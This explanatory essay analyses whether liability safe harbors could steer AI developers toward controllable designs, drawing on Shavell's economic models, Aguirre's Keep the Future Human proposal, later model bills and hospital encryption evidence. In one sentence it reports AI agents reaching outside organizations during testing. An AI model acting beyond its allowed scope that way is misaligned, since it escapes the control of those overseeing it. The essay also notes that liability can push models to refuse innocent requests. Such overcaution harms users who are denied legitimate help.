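# Whether liability safe harbors can steer AI developers toward controllable system designs

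## What a liability safe harbor is and how it could change a design

A liability safe harbor is a rule that removes or reduces a party's legal liability if the party meets stated conditions. For example, a state may spare a company some of the consequences of a data breach if the company had encrypted the stolen files. Similar rules protect websites that host other people's uploads, employers that face harassment claims, and companies that report their own violations.

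Lawmakers have begun to consider such rules for developers of artificial intelligence (AI). *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes two American bills that would trade protection from lawsuits for outside audits or published documentation. A more ambitious proposal targets the design of the system itself. It would make developers pay for any harm from systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, and would shield developers whose systems lack at least one of these properties. Autonomy here means how far a system acts and completes multi-step tasks without human direction, and generality means how wide a range of tasks it can perform. The proposal is meant to lead developers to choose controllable designs, which let people limit, supervise, correct and stop what a system does. Whether it would work depends mostly on developers' financial incentives, and economists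 worked out much of how liability affects such incentives decades before AI agents existed.

### What separates a safe harbor from its neighbors

*What Is a Safe Harbor?*, a glossary entry from the law firm Winston & Strawn, defines the term as a provision that protects against liability or another penalty "when certain conditions are met." A safe harbor's effect on design depends on those conditions, which can specify what a party must do or what its product must be. If the condition is to commission an audit, a company can meet it without changing the product. A condition that the system cannot spend money without a person's approval applies directly to the design.

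Full immunity is unconditional, so it gives a company no reason to change anything. GitHub's *Safe harbors for software collaboration, part 1* (2020) compares two American internet laws. Section 230 broadly protects platforms from liability as the publisher or speaker of content they moderate, with exceptions for matters such as federal crimes and intellectual property. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects a platform that hosts infringing material only if the platform meets the statute's conditions. A damages cap limits how much a losing defendant pays, and the limit is usually the same for careless and careful defendants.

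A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that a court draws unless the other side disproves it. Haykel suggests a presumption against developers. If a plaintiff showed that an injury resulted from an AI agent's departure from published reliability methods or industry best practice, the court would presume the developer liable unless the developer proved otherwise. A presumption in the developer's favor would work like a weak safe harbor, since the injured person could still win with enough evidence. Many true safe harbors are affirmative defenses, which defeat a claim if the defendant proves them, so a company that wants the protection must prove that the safe harbor's condition holds.

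An exemption from regulation frees a product from approval or inspection, but anyone the product hurts can still sue. Shavell (1983) points out in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that satisfying every regulation does not normally make a company immune from suit either. A safe harbor is an exception to that principle, and economists disagree about whether the exception is wise.

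### Fault, strict liability and the value of a shield

The value of a safe harbor depends on how much liability it removes, and therefore on the rule that would otherwise apply. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes the two basic rules. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, or fault-based liability, it pays only if its care fell below a standard that the court sets. Negligence is the dominant rule, and strict liability mainly covers especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo et al., 2024) explains that American law also holds commercial sellers strictly liable for defective products, although a plaintiff must still prove the defect.

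In the simplest model, strict liability and negligence lead to the same precautions. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm. Society does best when *x* + *p(x)h* is as small as possible. A strictly liable firm bears that whole sum and so minimizes it. Under negligence, a firm spends just enough to meet the court's standard of care, because it is then not liable for the harm. If the court correctly sets the standard at the level that minimizes the sum, the firm spends the same amount under either rule.

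Negligence and strict liability differ in how much of a risky activity they lead a firm to undertake. Under negligence, a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it does too much of the activity. Shavell extends this point to anything courts would struggle to include in a standard of care, such as research and development. The choice between an autonomous AI system and a limited one seems to be such a case. A jury can judge whether a developer tested its agent properly much more easily than whether it should have built something other than an agent. Negligence may therefore improve testing without changing the design, which is the best argument for strict liability on the riskier design.

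Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues against strict liability. Much of the benefit of a general AI model goes to people who never pay the developer for it, and strict liability makes the developer pay for harms without rewarding it for those benefits. A developer that must pay whenever someone misuses a piece of code has a strong incentive to make its model withhold that code, even if most people who ask for it have innocent purposes. Negligence lets a court weigh the benefits. Defenders of strict liability reply that governments can subsidize what is beneficial. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not weaken the incentive to withhold the code, and that a subsidy for particular capabilities in particular circumstances would take more expertise than legislatures are likely to have.

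The liability that a safe harbor would remove is unsettled for AI. Haykel notes that American courts have typically treated standalone software as a service outside product liability. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* describes a contrary ruling, in which the court treated Character Technologies' chatbot model as a product and let the claims proceed. According to Ramakrishnan, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would stretch existing doctrine, since courts have generally refused to apply it to sellers of dangerous items, as opposed to users. The proposal to impose strict liability for highly autonomous systems therefore probably needs a statute. Without one, a safe harbor would protect a developer only from negligence and product claims that might have failed anyway.

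### When liability deters poorly

Both rules assume that the firm expects to pay. Shavell relaxed that assumption by adding two quantities to the model: *q*, the probability that anyone sues after the harm occurs, and *y*, the firm's assets. The firm now minimizes

*x* + *p(x)* · *q* · min(*h*, *y*)

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If *q* is below one, or *y* is below *h*, the firm takes too little care.

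The asset limit makes a firm judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full damages a court could award, so the threat of those damages does not fully deter it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who treats a possible $100,000 judgment like a $30,000 one. Similarly, a utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility can lose only $100 million. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that the prospect of a government bailout also caps a firm's losses. How much AI developers could pay is a separate question, but some people who might misuse their systems clearly could not pay full damages. Weil and colleagues mention terrorist groups, which no damages award would deter.

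Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* calls the other failure the "disappearing defendant" problem, in which the injurer never comes to court. Harm may be hard to trace, may appear only years later, or may be spread across so many people that no victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. In principle, courts can correct for this by raising damages to *h*/*q*, so that a firm that faces suit half the time pays double. But doubling the award doesn't help if the firm could not have paid the original one. Rules that require minimum assets or liability insurance address the shortage of money directly, and Shavell (2005) notes that they can also improve victims' chances of compensation.

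Strict liability can even lead a firm with few assets to take less care than it would under a negligence rule. In Shavell's model, such a firm may still meet a negligence standard because doing so eliminates its liability, whereas under strict liability more care only makes an accident less likely. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a reply to Shavell, finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence if care costs money. Shavell's model assumes that care does not cost money, but most precautions in AI development do.

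These weaknesses are the usual case for safety regulation, and a safe harbor resembles regulation in stating in advance how much care is enough. The dispute is over what should happen to liability once a firm complies. In Shavell's 1983 model, it is generally better to keep both regulation and liability, unless the threat of suit is very weak. In his numerical example, where firms have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of suit, the best regulatory standard is $86.12 of care if regulation works alone. If liability stays in place, the best standard is only $70, because most firms then spend more than that anyway. A safe harbor that ends liability at the standard removes their reason to exceed it. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) starts instead from the problem that courts make mistakes. Unpredictable verdicts deter firms from useful activity,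 and society gains in some situations if compliance blocks lawsuits entirely and in others if it only reduces the penalty. Which view fits better depends on whether the larger danger is that firms will do only the minimum or that they will never enter the market.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm can build one of two products (amounts are in millions of dollars). Design A is autonomous, earns 100, and has a 5% chance of causing 600 of harm, for an expected harm of 30. Design B is limited, earns 80, and has a 1% chance of causing 300 of harm, for an expected harm of 3. After subtracting expected harm, A is worth 70 and B is worth 77, so B is better for society (unless A has large benefits that the firm cannot charge for, which is Ramakrishnan's worry). Suppose also that under fault-based liability the firm pays for only 30% of expected harm, because some victims never sue and others cannot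 prove carelessness.

| Legal treatment | A nets | B nets | Firm builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability for both | 100 − 9 = 91 | 80 − 0.9 = 79.1 | A |
| Fault-based for A, full immunity for B | 91 | 80 | A |
| Full strict liability for A, fault-based for B | 100 − 30 = 70 | 79.1 | B |
| The same, but the firm can pay at most 200 | 100 − 10 = 90 | 79.1 | A |
| The same as the third row, but the firm labels A as limited, at a cost of 2 | 100 − 2 − 9 = 89 | 79.1 | A, mislabeled |

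A shield alone does almost nothing here, because complete immunity for B is worth 0.9 to the firm and A leads by nearly 12. Strict liability on A puts B ahead, and it would do so even without a shield. If both designs faced full strict liability, B would net 77 and A would net 70. The shield becomes decisive when enforcement against A is somewhat incomplete. If strict liability recovered only 72% of expected harm, A would net 78.4, which is more than B would net without the shield (77.8) but less than B would net with it (79.1).

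The scheme fails if strict liability recovers much less of the harm. If every victim sues successfully, the firm prefers B only when it can pay at least about 418. Even if the firm has unlimited assets, strict liability must recover at least about 70% of A's expected harm.

The last row of the table shows compliance theater, meaning measures that satisfy a legal condition without reducing the harm it was meant to reduce. The firm spends 2 on labels and documents, keeps the autonomous product, and gets the lenient treatment meant for B. Expected harm stays at 30. If courts detect the sham after an accident with probability *p* and impose full strict liability, the firm's expected payment rises from 9 toward 30 as *p* increases, and the sham nets 89 − 21*p*. This is more than B nets until *p* exceeds about 47%, so catching one sham in three would not stop the practice. Making the condition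 more expensive to fake could stop it. If faking compliance cost 12 instead of 2, the firm would build B even with no chance of exposure.

### What to ask of a real safe harbor

Real industries do not publish figures like these, but the example shows what to check. One question is whether the shield changed a design or a business choice. Companies can build a different product, but they can also leave a market, change their contracts, or change nothing and still receive the protection. Another question is whether harm fell, which a design change does not guarantee. Users may rely too much on a limited product, or customers may move to a riskier supplier that never sought the shield.

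Safe harbors also differ in who checks the condition, and when. A regulator may inspect a product before it goes on sale, or an auditor paid by the company may certify it. Often nobody checks until an injured person sues, and then *p* depends on whether that person can get the evidence and afford the case.

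## The proposal to shield AI systems that are weak, narrow or passive

The proposal to pair strict liability for the riskiest AI systems with shields for the rest comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded and directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. He published it in March 2025 in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that argues against building artificial general intelligence (AGI) until people can guarantee control over it. The essay's introductory page, *We must not build AI to replace humans*, lists liability as one of four measures, along with oversight of computing power, caps on computing power, and safety standards that rise with risk. The chapter *How to not build AGI* explains the reasoning behind the liability measure, and the *Appendixes* give the legal details.

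### What would carry strict liability

Aguirre takes the letters of AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. Intelligence here means capability. A highly capable system matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a highly capable general system matches them across a broad range of tasks. Many systems are high in only one or two of the three properties. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is highly capable but not general. Aguirre thinks the most acute risks come from systems that are high in all three.

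The law would treat creating or operating such a system as abnormally dangerous, a legal category that already covers explosives. Developers and hosting companies, but not end users, would be strictly, jointly and severally liable for any harm the system causes. Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the whole award from any one of the liable companies, which then divide the cost among themselves. Aguirre wants this because many companies may contribute to one AI product. It would also ease the judgment-proof problem, since a rich hosting company could pay what a small developer could not.

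Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Aguirre expects ordinary lawsuits to take years and to end in fines that large AI companies barely notice. The threat of prison deters an executive even if the company has no money left to lose. But because this personal liability depends on fault, an executive who carefully builds a very dangerous system would put only the company's money at risk.

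### Five ways back to fault-based liability

A developer that qualifies for one of Aguirre's safe harbors does not become immune. Its liability reverts to the ordinary rules, which in the United States are mostly fault-based. Any one of five qualifying conditions is enough:

- Low compute: the developer trains and runs the model below a threshold at least ten times lower than Aguirre's proposed legal caps. The caps start at 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) for training and 10²⁰ per second for running the model, so the threshold could be at most 10²⁶ and 10¹⁹.
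- Weak: the system performs, roughly, below human expert level at the tasks for which the developer intends it.
- Narrow: the system has a fixed and quite limited range of tasks, and its developer designed and trained it specifically for them.
- Passive: the system has very little ability, "even under modest modification", to act or perform complex multistep tasks without direct human involvement and control.
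- Guaranteed safe, secure and controllable: the developer has a proof of safety, or a risk analysis that finds a negligible level of expected harm.

The narrow, passive and guaranteed conditions reward design choices, but a company can lose the shield for weakness just by improving its model. Suppose a personal assistant qualifies as weak this year, but a better model would disqualify it next year. Even if the assistant's permissions and controls stay the same, the developer would have to hold the model back, redesign the product to meet another condition, or accept strict liability.

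The definition of "weak" also leaves a gap. It is based on how a system compares with experts at its intended tasks, whereas Aguirre's definition of strong intelligence is based on the tasks the system does best. An agent sold to book travel could be mediocre at that but excellent at hacking, which would make it weak under the safe harbor and highly capable under Aguirre's definition. The safe harbor's definition is easier to exploit because the developer decides what the product is for.

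The proposal also needs a numerical threshold for "negligible" expected harm. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of $1 trillion in damage is an expected harm of $1 million a year. A large developer could call that negligible, though the people exposed to the disaster might disagree.

### Who would check

For most of the safe harbors, the developer would prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A government agency or a government-credentialed auditor would then approve or reject it. This review can happen before anyone is hurt, so it would not depend on whether an injured person can get the evidence and afford a lawsuit.

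The proposal leaves the definitions of terms like "narrow" and "passive" to standards that consortia of AI companies would develop with nonprofits and agencies. Those standards would also guide courts when a developer never applied for a safe harbor. The industry would therefore help decide which systems qualify for protection, which creates an obvious opportunity for companies to comply in appearance only. Aguirre does not specify who would pay the auditors, or whether a supposedly passive system would keep its approval after someone discovers that customers can easily turn it into an agent.

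The compute condition is much simpler. A developer needs only credible estimates of the total computation used in training and the maximum rate of computation when the model runs. Companies can count computation, so nobody has to judge how a system might behave. Aguirre would require developers to report these figures anyway for models above 10²⁵ FLOP of training or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second of operation. Developers could begin with good-faith quarterly estimates but would eventually have to prove the figures cryptographically.

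The accounting rules in Keep the Future Human close one loophole. A company can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, and get much of the large model's ability with far less computation. The rules therefore add the computation used to train the large model to the small model's total. A fine-tuned model's total likewise includes all the computation used to train the original model.

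The compute condition is simple but inexact. Aguirre acknowledges that computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He cites research in which the computation needed for a given level of image-recognition performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved at that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 10²⁵ in two and a half years. A fixed threshold would shield increasingly capable systems, so lawmakers would have to keep lowering it.

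### Sorting actual systems

Each of Aguirre's main examples lacks one of the three properties. A limited personal assistant can be general and autonomous and still qualify as weak. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so it would avoid the enhanced liability, though it would still face considerable existing regulation. A highly capable general system would qualify as passive if it were largely incapable of independent action. Systems that lack two of the properties could claim a safe harbor more easily.

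Some of his classifications are less clear. He describes AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as narrow, but lists its successor MuZero as strongly general, apparently because it learned several board games and dozens of video games without knowing their rules in advance. One could also describe all of that as a single task, playing games, so whether a system is narrow seems to depend on how broadly one describes its task.

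Coding agents are a more important test. In a typical coding agent, a language model proposes a command, another program runs it, and the model reads the result and proposes the next command. The agent can work this way for hours. Users can often either approve each command or let the agent run unattended.

The product fails Aguirre's definition of passive even with approval switched on and a person directly involved at every step, because switching approval off is surely a modest modification. The chat model inside the product is harder to classify. A competent programmer can write the loop that turns it into an agent in an afternoon. If that counts as a modest modification, hardly any capable general model is passive, and a developer would have to impair its model's ability to plan to qualify for the shield. If it doesn't count, a developer could keep the shield while its customers build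 agents from the model.

Aguirre's example of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, doesn't settle this. He lists it as lacking strong autonomy, even though his definition of strong autonomy includes systems that people can easily make autonomous. Programmers built agents on GPT-4, but the agents often got stuck. GPT-4 fell outside the definition mostly because it was bad at long tasks, and newer models are much better at them.

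A coding agent is probably not narrow either. A vendor may sell it only for programming, but the underlying model is usually trained much more broadly, and code can operate almost anything connected to a computer. Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he expected one system could help with drug discovery, help someone develop dangerous biological compounds, and hack autonomously, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He concluded that such systems will be hard to handle with liability rules written sector by sector.

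The best coding agents now match experts at much of their intended work, so their developers would struggle to call them weak. Aguirre does not say what share of tasks a system must fail at to count as weak. The leading agents also run on models that probably took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so they would most likely fall under strict liability. An agent trained just below the compute threshold would escape strict liability, however autonomous it was.

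### Tool AI and guaranteed control

Aguirre hopes to encourage designs he calls Tool AI. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* defines this as AI that is a controllable tool for people to use, rather than an uncontrollable rival or replacement. People should stay closely involved in what the system does and should not hand over key decisions. To the extent that the system acts on its own, it needs guarantees that limit what it can do. Tool AI can still be dangerous, and Aguirre compares it to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

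Aguirre defines a guarantee as a probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe the number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish figures like the average time between failures. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. Aguirre notes that such proofs are possible today for quite short programs and simple properties, and he hopes AI will help extend them to the software that surrounds a model and perhaps to models themselves.

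For a coding agent, a proof might establish that the surrounding software never lets the model reach the open internet. That restriction limits the agent, but the proof would not show that the code the agent writes is harmless once a person installs it elsewhere. It might therefore fail to satisfy a condition on total expected harm.

Aguirre also favors composite systems, in which several AI components and ordinary programs work together in ways that people can monitor. No single component would be close to AGI, but the whole could be general and highly capable. Each component might easily qualify for a safe harbor, but the assembled system would qualify only if it were passive or came with a guarantee. He leaves open whether a component's maker would keep its shield after another company built the component into a larger system. If the maker lost the shield, its exposure under joint and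 several liability could be enormous.

He concedes that the three properties are hard to keep apart. Pushing one very far tends to raise the others, and it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. As remedies, he suggests training "myopic" models with a reduced ability to plan, or building "oracles" that avoid answering questions about what actions to take. Both would make the product less useful for many customers. As in the worked example above, the shield alone would probably not make up for the lost revenue, so most of the push toward passive designs would have to come from strict liability on the alternative.

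### Why liability comes first, and what replaces it

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre calls liability "not the right mechanism" for protecting people when a new technology could do harm on a large scale. He wants regulators with real power, as aviation and medicine have. His plan still starts with liability because regulation is slow and companies will fight it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. Developers are already liable for damage they cause, so a legislature could clarify the rule for the riskiest systems without waiting for detailed technical standards.

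He hopes that companies would respond by not developing full AGI until they could make it trustworthy and controllable. If they went ahead anyway, the same law would let judges order them to stop activities that endanger the public. Such an injunction is useful where damages are a weak deterrent, because it can stop a project before any harm occurs and works equally well against a company that could never pay for a disaster.

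The argument about speed applies better to strict liability than to the shields. A legislature could impose strict liability in one sentence, but most of the shields need an agency, qualified auditors and agreed definitions, which are much of what makes regulation slow. The compute condition could take effect almost immediately. Until the other conditions were ready, though, a developer with a passive system above the compute threshold could not be sure it was protected, and that uncertainty weakens the incentive to choose the passive design.

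Once regulation arrives, complying with it could become the safe harbor, and the shields for weak, narrow and passive systems could turn into lighter regulatory treatment. Aguirre sketches five risk tiers:

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
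| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent safety audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus requirements such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

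The middle tiers have lighter requirements than the top ones, but they are still substantial. A capable, general and passive system would be in RT-2, so its developer would have to register it before training and pass independent audits before deployment. Aguirre would also move some systems up because of their subject matter. For example, he says an expert virology system should probably be in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. The liability scheme has no such exception, so the same system would meet two of the conditions for a shield from strict liability even though it could help someone make a pathogen.

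Shavell's objection to letting compliance end liability applies less strongly here, because a developer that met the regulatory standard would apparently still face fault-based liability. It would therefore keep some reason to do more than the regulator required, though that reason would be weaker if courts treated compliance as proof of reasonable care.

### Replies and later proposals

Few published replies deal with the liability scheme itself. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, the former congressman Brad Carson and the technologist Jaron Lanier all endorsed the essay, but their statements don't discuss the safe harbors. Bourgon told the Canadian committee that liability can be useful but does not resolve his largest concerns. Ramakrishnan, who doesn't address Aguirre by name, goes further and calls after-the-fact liability alone "in certain respects perverse" as a way to govern frontier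 AI. Because society relies heavily on developers to discover and reduce the risks, Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to make sure they do. Aguirre agrees about where policy should end up, but the two differ on whether strict liability is a good way to start.

The Future of Life Institute had proposed a simpler division before the essay. In response to a proposed European directive on AI liability, it recommended strict liability for general-purpose systems (Fernandez, 2023). Other high-risk systems would face fault-based liability, with the defendant having to disprove fault. Generality alone decided which rule applied, so a passive general-purpose system would have had no shield. The European Commission later withdrew the directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that some members of the European Parliament have renewed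 the call for liability rules after incidents in which companies' AI agents reached outside organizations during testing. Aguirre's rule would cover harm of this kind because it applies to creating a system as well as operating it.

In July 2026 the institute published a model bill for American states that keeps Aguirre's strict liability and drops most of his shields. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would make developers strictly, jointly and severally liable for catastrophes that their frontier models cause. A catastrophe means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill covers only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a training run, the highest value that Aguirre's compute threshold could take. The institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies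 Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), explains that victims cannot be expected to prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developers' labs.

The bill keeps versions of two of Aguirre's five conditions. It excludes developers below the compute threshold and models designed and deployed only for a single, well-defined task in a constrained environment. It has no safe harbor for a passive system or for one with a safety guarantee. The bill also requires that a model be capable of causing a catastrophe, but a model that has caused one meets that test. No agency would approve anything in advance, so a developer would learn whether its model counted as single-task only when a court decided.

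Under this bill, a developer that makes its general model passive gains only the money it saves by causing fewer catastrophes. That could be a strong incentive if developers expected to pay for catastrophes in full, but these are the harms they are least likely to be able to afford. The bill also doesn't cover smaller accidents. If an agent destroyed $900 million of property and did no other harm, its developer would face only the ordinary liability rules, whereas Aguirre's scheme would make the developer of a highly autonomous, general and capable agent strictly liable for all of it.

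A companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), addresses controllable design more directly. Courts deciding whether a model was defective would consider whether its controls suited its level of autonomy. A suitable control might be human approval of each action for a model that works interactively, or live monitoring and the ability to intervene for one that works under supervision. These controls would help a developer's defense but not guarantee its success. A control that is impractical to use would not rule out a defect, and compliance with regulations or industry standards would not defeat liability by itself.

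Superficial compliance is harder under this approach than it would be with an approved label. If an agent asks for permission so often that users click "yes" without reading, an auditor might certify it as passive, but a court could still find it defective after an accident. The approach is also less predictable, because a developer can't know in advance whether its controls are good enough.

The Future of Life Institute has since turned to the regulation that Aguirre wanted to come after liability. On December 4, 2026, it published its proposed *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys dangerous AI systems and would ban the most dangerous ones.

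## Data-breach laws that exempt encrypted data

American data-breach laws contain one of the few safe harbors whose effect on a technical choice economists have measured. California's law took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every other state had one. These laws generally require a company that loses personal data to tell the affected people promptly (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023, *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*). Nearly every state exempts encrypted data in some form, according to the law firm McDonald Hopkins. Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with a secret key can read it.

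The exemption removes the duty to notify, along with the consequences of notice, such as bad publicity and lost customers. Liability for the breach itself remains, so people harmed by it can still sue, but they are unlikely to if they never hear about it. In Shavell's model, the exemption lowers *q*, the probability of a lawsuit, without changing the legal rule.

A federal rule for health data, which took effect after most of the state laws, works similarly. Holland & Hart's *Encrypt Your Devices or Face HIPAA Penalties* (2019) explains that a hospital need not report a lost laptop if it encrypted the patient data by an approved method and the key is safe. Regulators can still penalize the hospital for poor security. One medical center that lost an unencrypted laptop and flash drive agreed to pay $3 million. The exemption rewards a choice that regulators encourage but don't always require,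 since the federal security rule lets an organization use another safeguard if it documents why that safeguard is reasonable.

### Lost keys and weak encryption

Encryption protects data only if the key stays secret, but many early exemptions did not require this. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, reviewed the state laws in force at the end of 2008. Twenty-six states had blanket exemptions, which applied even if a thief also got the key. In another ten, the exemption did not apply if the key was compromised.

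In 2006, a thief took a laptop from the car of a nurse who worked for Troy Beaumont Hospital in Michigan. The laptop held the records of 28,400 patients, and the nurse had kept the username and password with it. A law that exempted all encrypted data would excuse the hospital from telling those patients, even though the thief could read everything. An AI law would have a similar flaw if it shielded any agent that had an approval feature, even when the customer had switched the feature off.

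Security experts also complained that most exemptions were worded so generally that even a trivial encryption algorithm could satisfy them. Companies that sold security software lobbied for broad exemptions and advertised their products as a way to avoid the cost of notification.

Some states later tightened their conditions. California and Illinois began to require notice when a thief takes the key along with the data, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2017). Tennessee went further and tried to abolish its exemption. McDonald-McClure and San Roman report in *Tennessee Amends Data Breach Notification Law* that the sponsor of the 2016 bill told fellow senators that thieves could now steal encrypted data almost as easily as unencrypted data. An encrypted laptop is as easy to steal as any other, but the thief can't necessarily read its files. The legislature passed the bill unanimously,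 although nobody presented evidence on the floor of either chamber that hackers could easily decipher encrypted data.

The repeal may have failed. Legislators deleted the word "unencrypted" from the definition of a breach but did not amend the definition of personal information, which arguably still covered only unencrypted data. WSGR Data Advisor's *Tennessee Updates Data Breach Notification Law* concluded that the state had kept its main exemption.

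After criticism, Tennessee restored the exemption in April 2017 with stricter conditions. Butler Snow's *Tennessee Legislature Amends Data Breach Laws* (2017) explains that the encryption must now meet a federal technical standard and that the exemption lapses if the key is breached too. Shinabarger's *Tennessee (Re)Amends its Data Breach Notification Law* (2017) reports that no other state law cited that standard at the time. The episode provides little evidence of how companies respond to losing a safe harbor, because the repeal lasted only nine months and lawyers disagreed about whether it had changed anything. But the restored exemption has much better conditions than the original, since a company no longer qualifies if its encryption is trivial or the key was stolen too.

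### Whether the exemption led hospitals to encrypt

Miller and Tucker tested the incentive on 4,325 American hospitals from 2005 to 2008. Hospitals are unusual in having an annual industry survey that records which software each one uses. Half of the annual responses over the whole period reported encryption, and the share reached 57% by 2008. States passed their laws at different times, and only some included a blanket exemption, so Miller and Tucker could compare how adoption changed under each kind of law.

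They also ran a falsification test, which looks for an effect where none should exist. Some states excluded hospitals from their notification laws, so an encryption exemption should make no difference to hospitals there.

| Type of state law | Hospitals using encryption before the law | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers hospitals, blanket exemption | 38% | 52% | 13 points |
| Covers hospitals, no blanket exemption | 50% | 54% | 4 points |
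| Excludes hospitals, blanket exemption | 47% | 54% | 8 points |
| Excludes hospitals, no blanket exemption | 50% | 58% | 7 points |

Where the law covered hospitals, encryption rose about nine points more with a blanket exemption than without one (calculated from unrounded figures), but the exemption made almost no difference where the law excluded them. One would expect this pattern if hospitals were responding to the exemption itself.

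The evidence isn't conclusive. Encryption was spreading quickly everywhere, and part of the larger rise among hospitals in the exemption states may have been catching up, since they started well behind and ended slightly below hospitals in states without a blanket exemption. The falsification test also depends on only seven states. Still, the exemption probably led some hospitals to buy encryption software, even though it only relieved them of a duty to notify.

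### Whether encryption reduced breaches

Miller and Tucker then looked at publicized data breaches, using a database that volunteers compiled from news reports and public records requests. In an average year, 1.9% of the hospitals had a publicized breach. Miller and Tucker compared hospitals with and without encryption in a simple statistical model that controlled for size, finances, other software, state and year. Hospitals with encryption were 0.4 percentage points more likely to have a breach (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.65).

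Hospitals that encrypt might differ from others in ways the survey doesn't record. For example, they may hold more valuable data, which would make them more likely both to buy encryption and to suffer a breach. To deal with this, Miller and Tucker estimated two equations together. In simplified form, they are:

Pr(encryption) = Φ(*a* · exemption + controls)

Pr(breach) = Φ(*b* · encryption + controls)

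Here Φ converts a score into a probability, and the model allows the unexplained parts of the two equations to be correlated. The exemption appears only in the first equation. If it affects breaches only by leading hospitals to encrypt, the change in breaches that accompanies this extra encryption can be used to estimate *b*, the effect of encryption itself. The joint model gave a larger increase, 1.5 points (1.0 to 1.9).

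The next table shows the results by type of breach. Effects are in percentage points, and asterisks mark those statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Type of breach | Hospitals affected per year | Simple model | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1.9% | +0.40* | +1.5* |
| Lost equipment | 0.66% | +0.08* | +0.26 |
| Theft | 0.79% | +0.01 | +0.61 |
| Fraud | 0.37% | +0.0002* | +0.14* |

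Neither model showed that encryption reduced any type of breach tested. The results exclude hacking because the data included only eight hacking cases, all at hospitals that had adopted encryption.

Even under the larger estimate, the law's effect would be small. If an exemption leads nine more hospitals in a hundred to encrypt, and encryption raises each one's yearly risk by 1.5 percentage points, the average risk across all hospitals rises by about 0.14 percentage points.

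### Reasons to doubt that encryption caused breaches

Encryption is associated with a 1.2 point higher risk when the estimate controls only for state and year. Adding controls for hospital characteristics reduces this to 0.6 points, and adding information about other software reduces it to 0.4. Large hospitals with elaborate computer systems were more likely to encrypt and also had more data to lose. Unrecorded differences of the same kind could explain some or all of the remaining association.

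The timing of security precautions can also mislead, because many firms add them after an attack. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, studied 993 Israeli firms and at first found that firms with more precautions had more incidents, partly for this reason. The relationship reversed when the study used whether a firm had fully implemented earlier government guidance to isolate precautions that probably came before the incidents. For large firms that used cloud services and sold online, adopting six basic precautions, including encryption, cut the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. This correction is imperfect because firms that follow government guidance may be more careful in other ways.

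Miller and Tucker checked for the timing problem by dropping the year in which a hospital first reported encryption. The estimate rose to about 1 point, so breaches that prompted a purchase in the same year don't explain the result.

The joint model avoids some of these problems but assumes that the exemption affects publicized breaches only through encryption. That assumption could fail if a notification law also makes breaches easier for volunteers to find. When Miller and Tucker excluded 39 cases that had appeared in official online databases, the estimate was still 1.2 points. An exemption should also make breaches at encrypted hospitals less likely to become public, which would bias the result in encryption's favor. The falsification test doesn't help here because it tests whether the exemption increased encryption, not whether encryption increased breaches.

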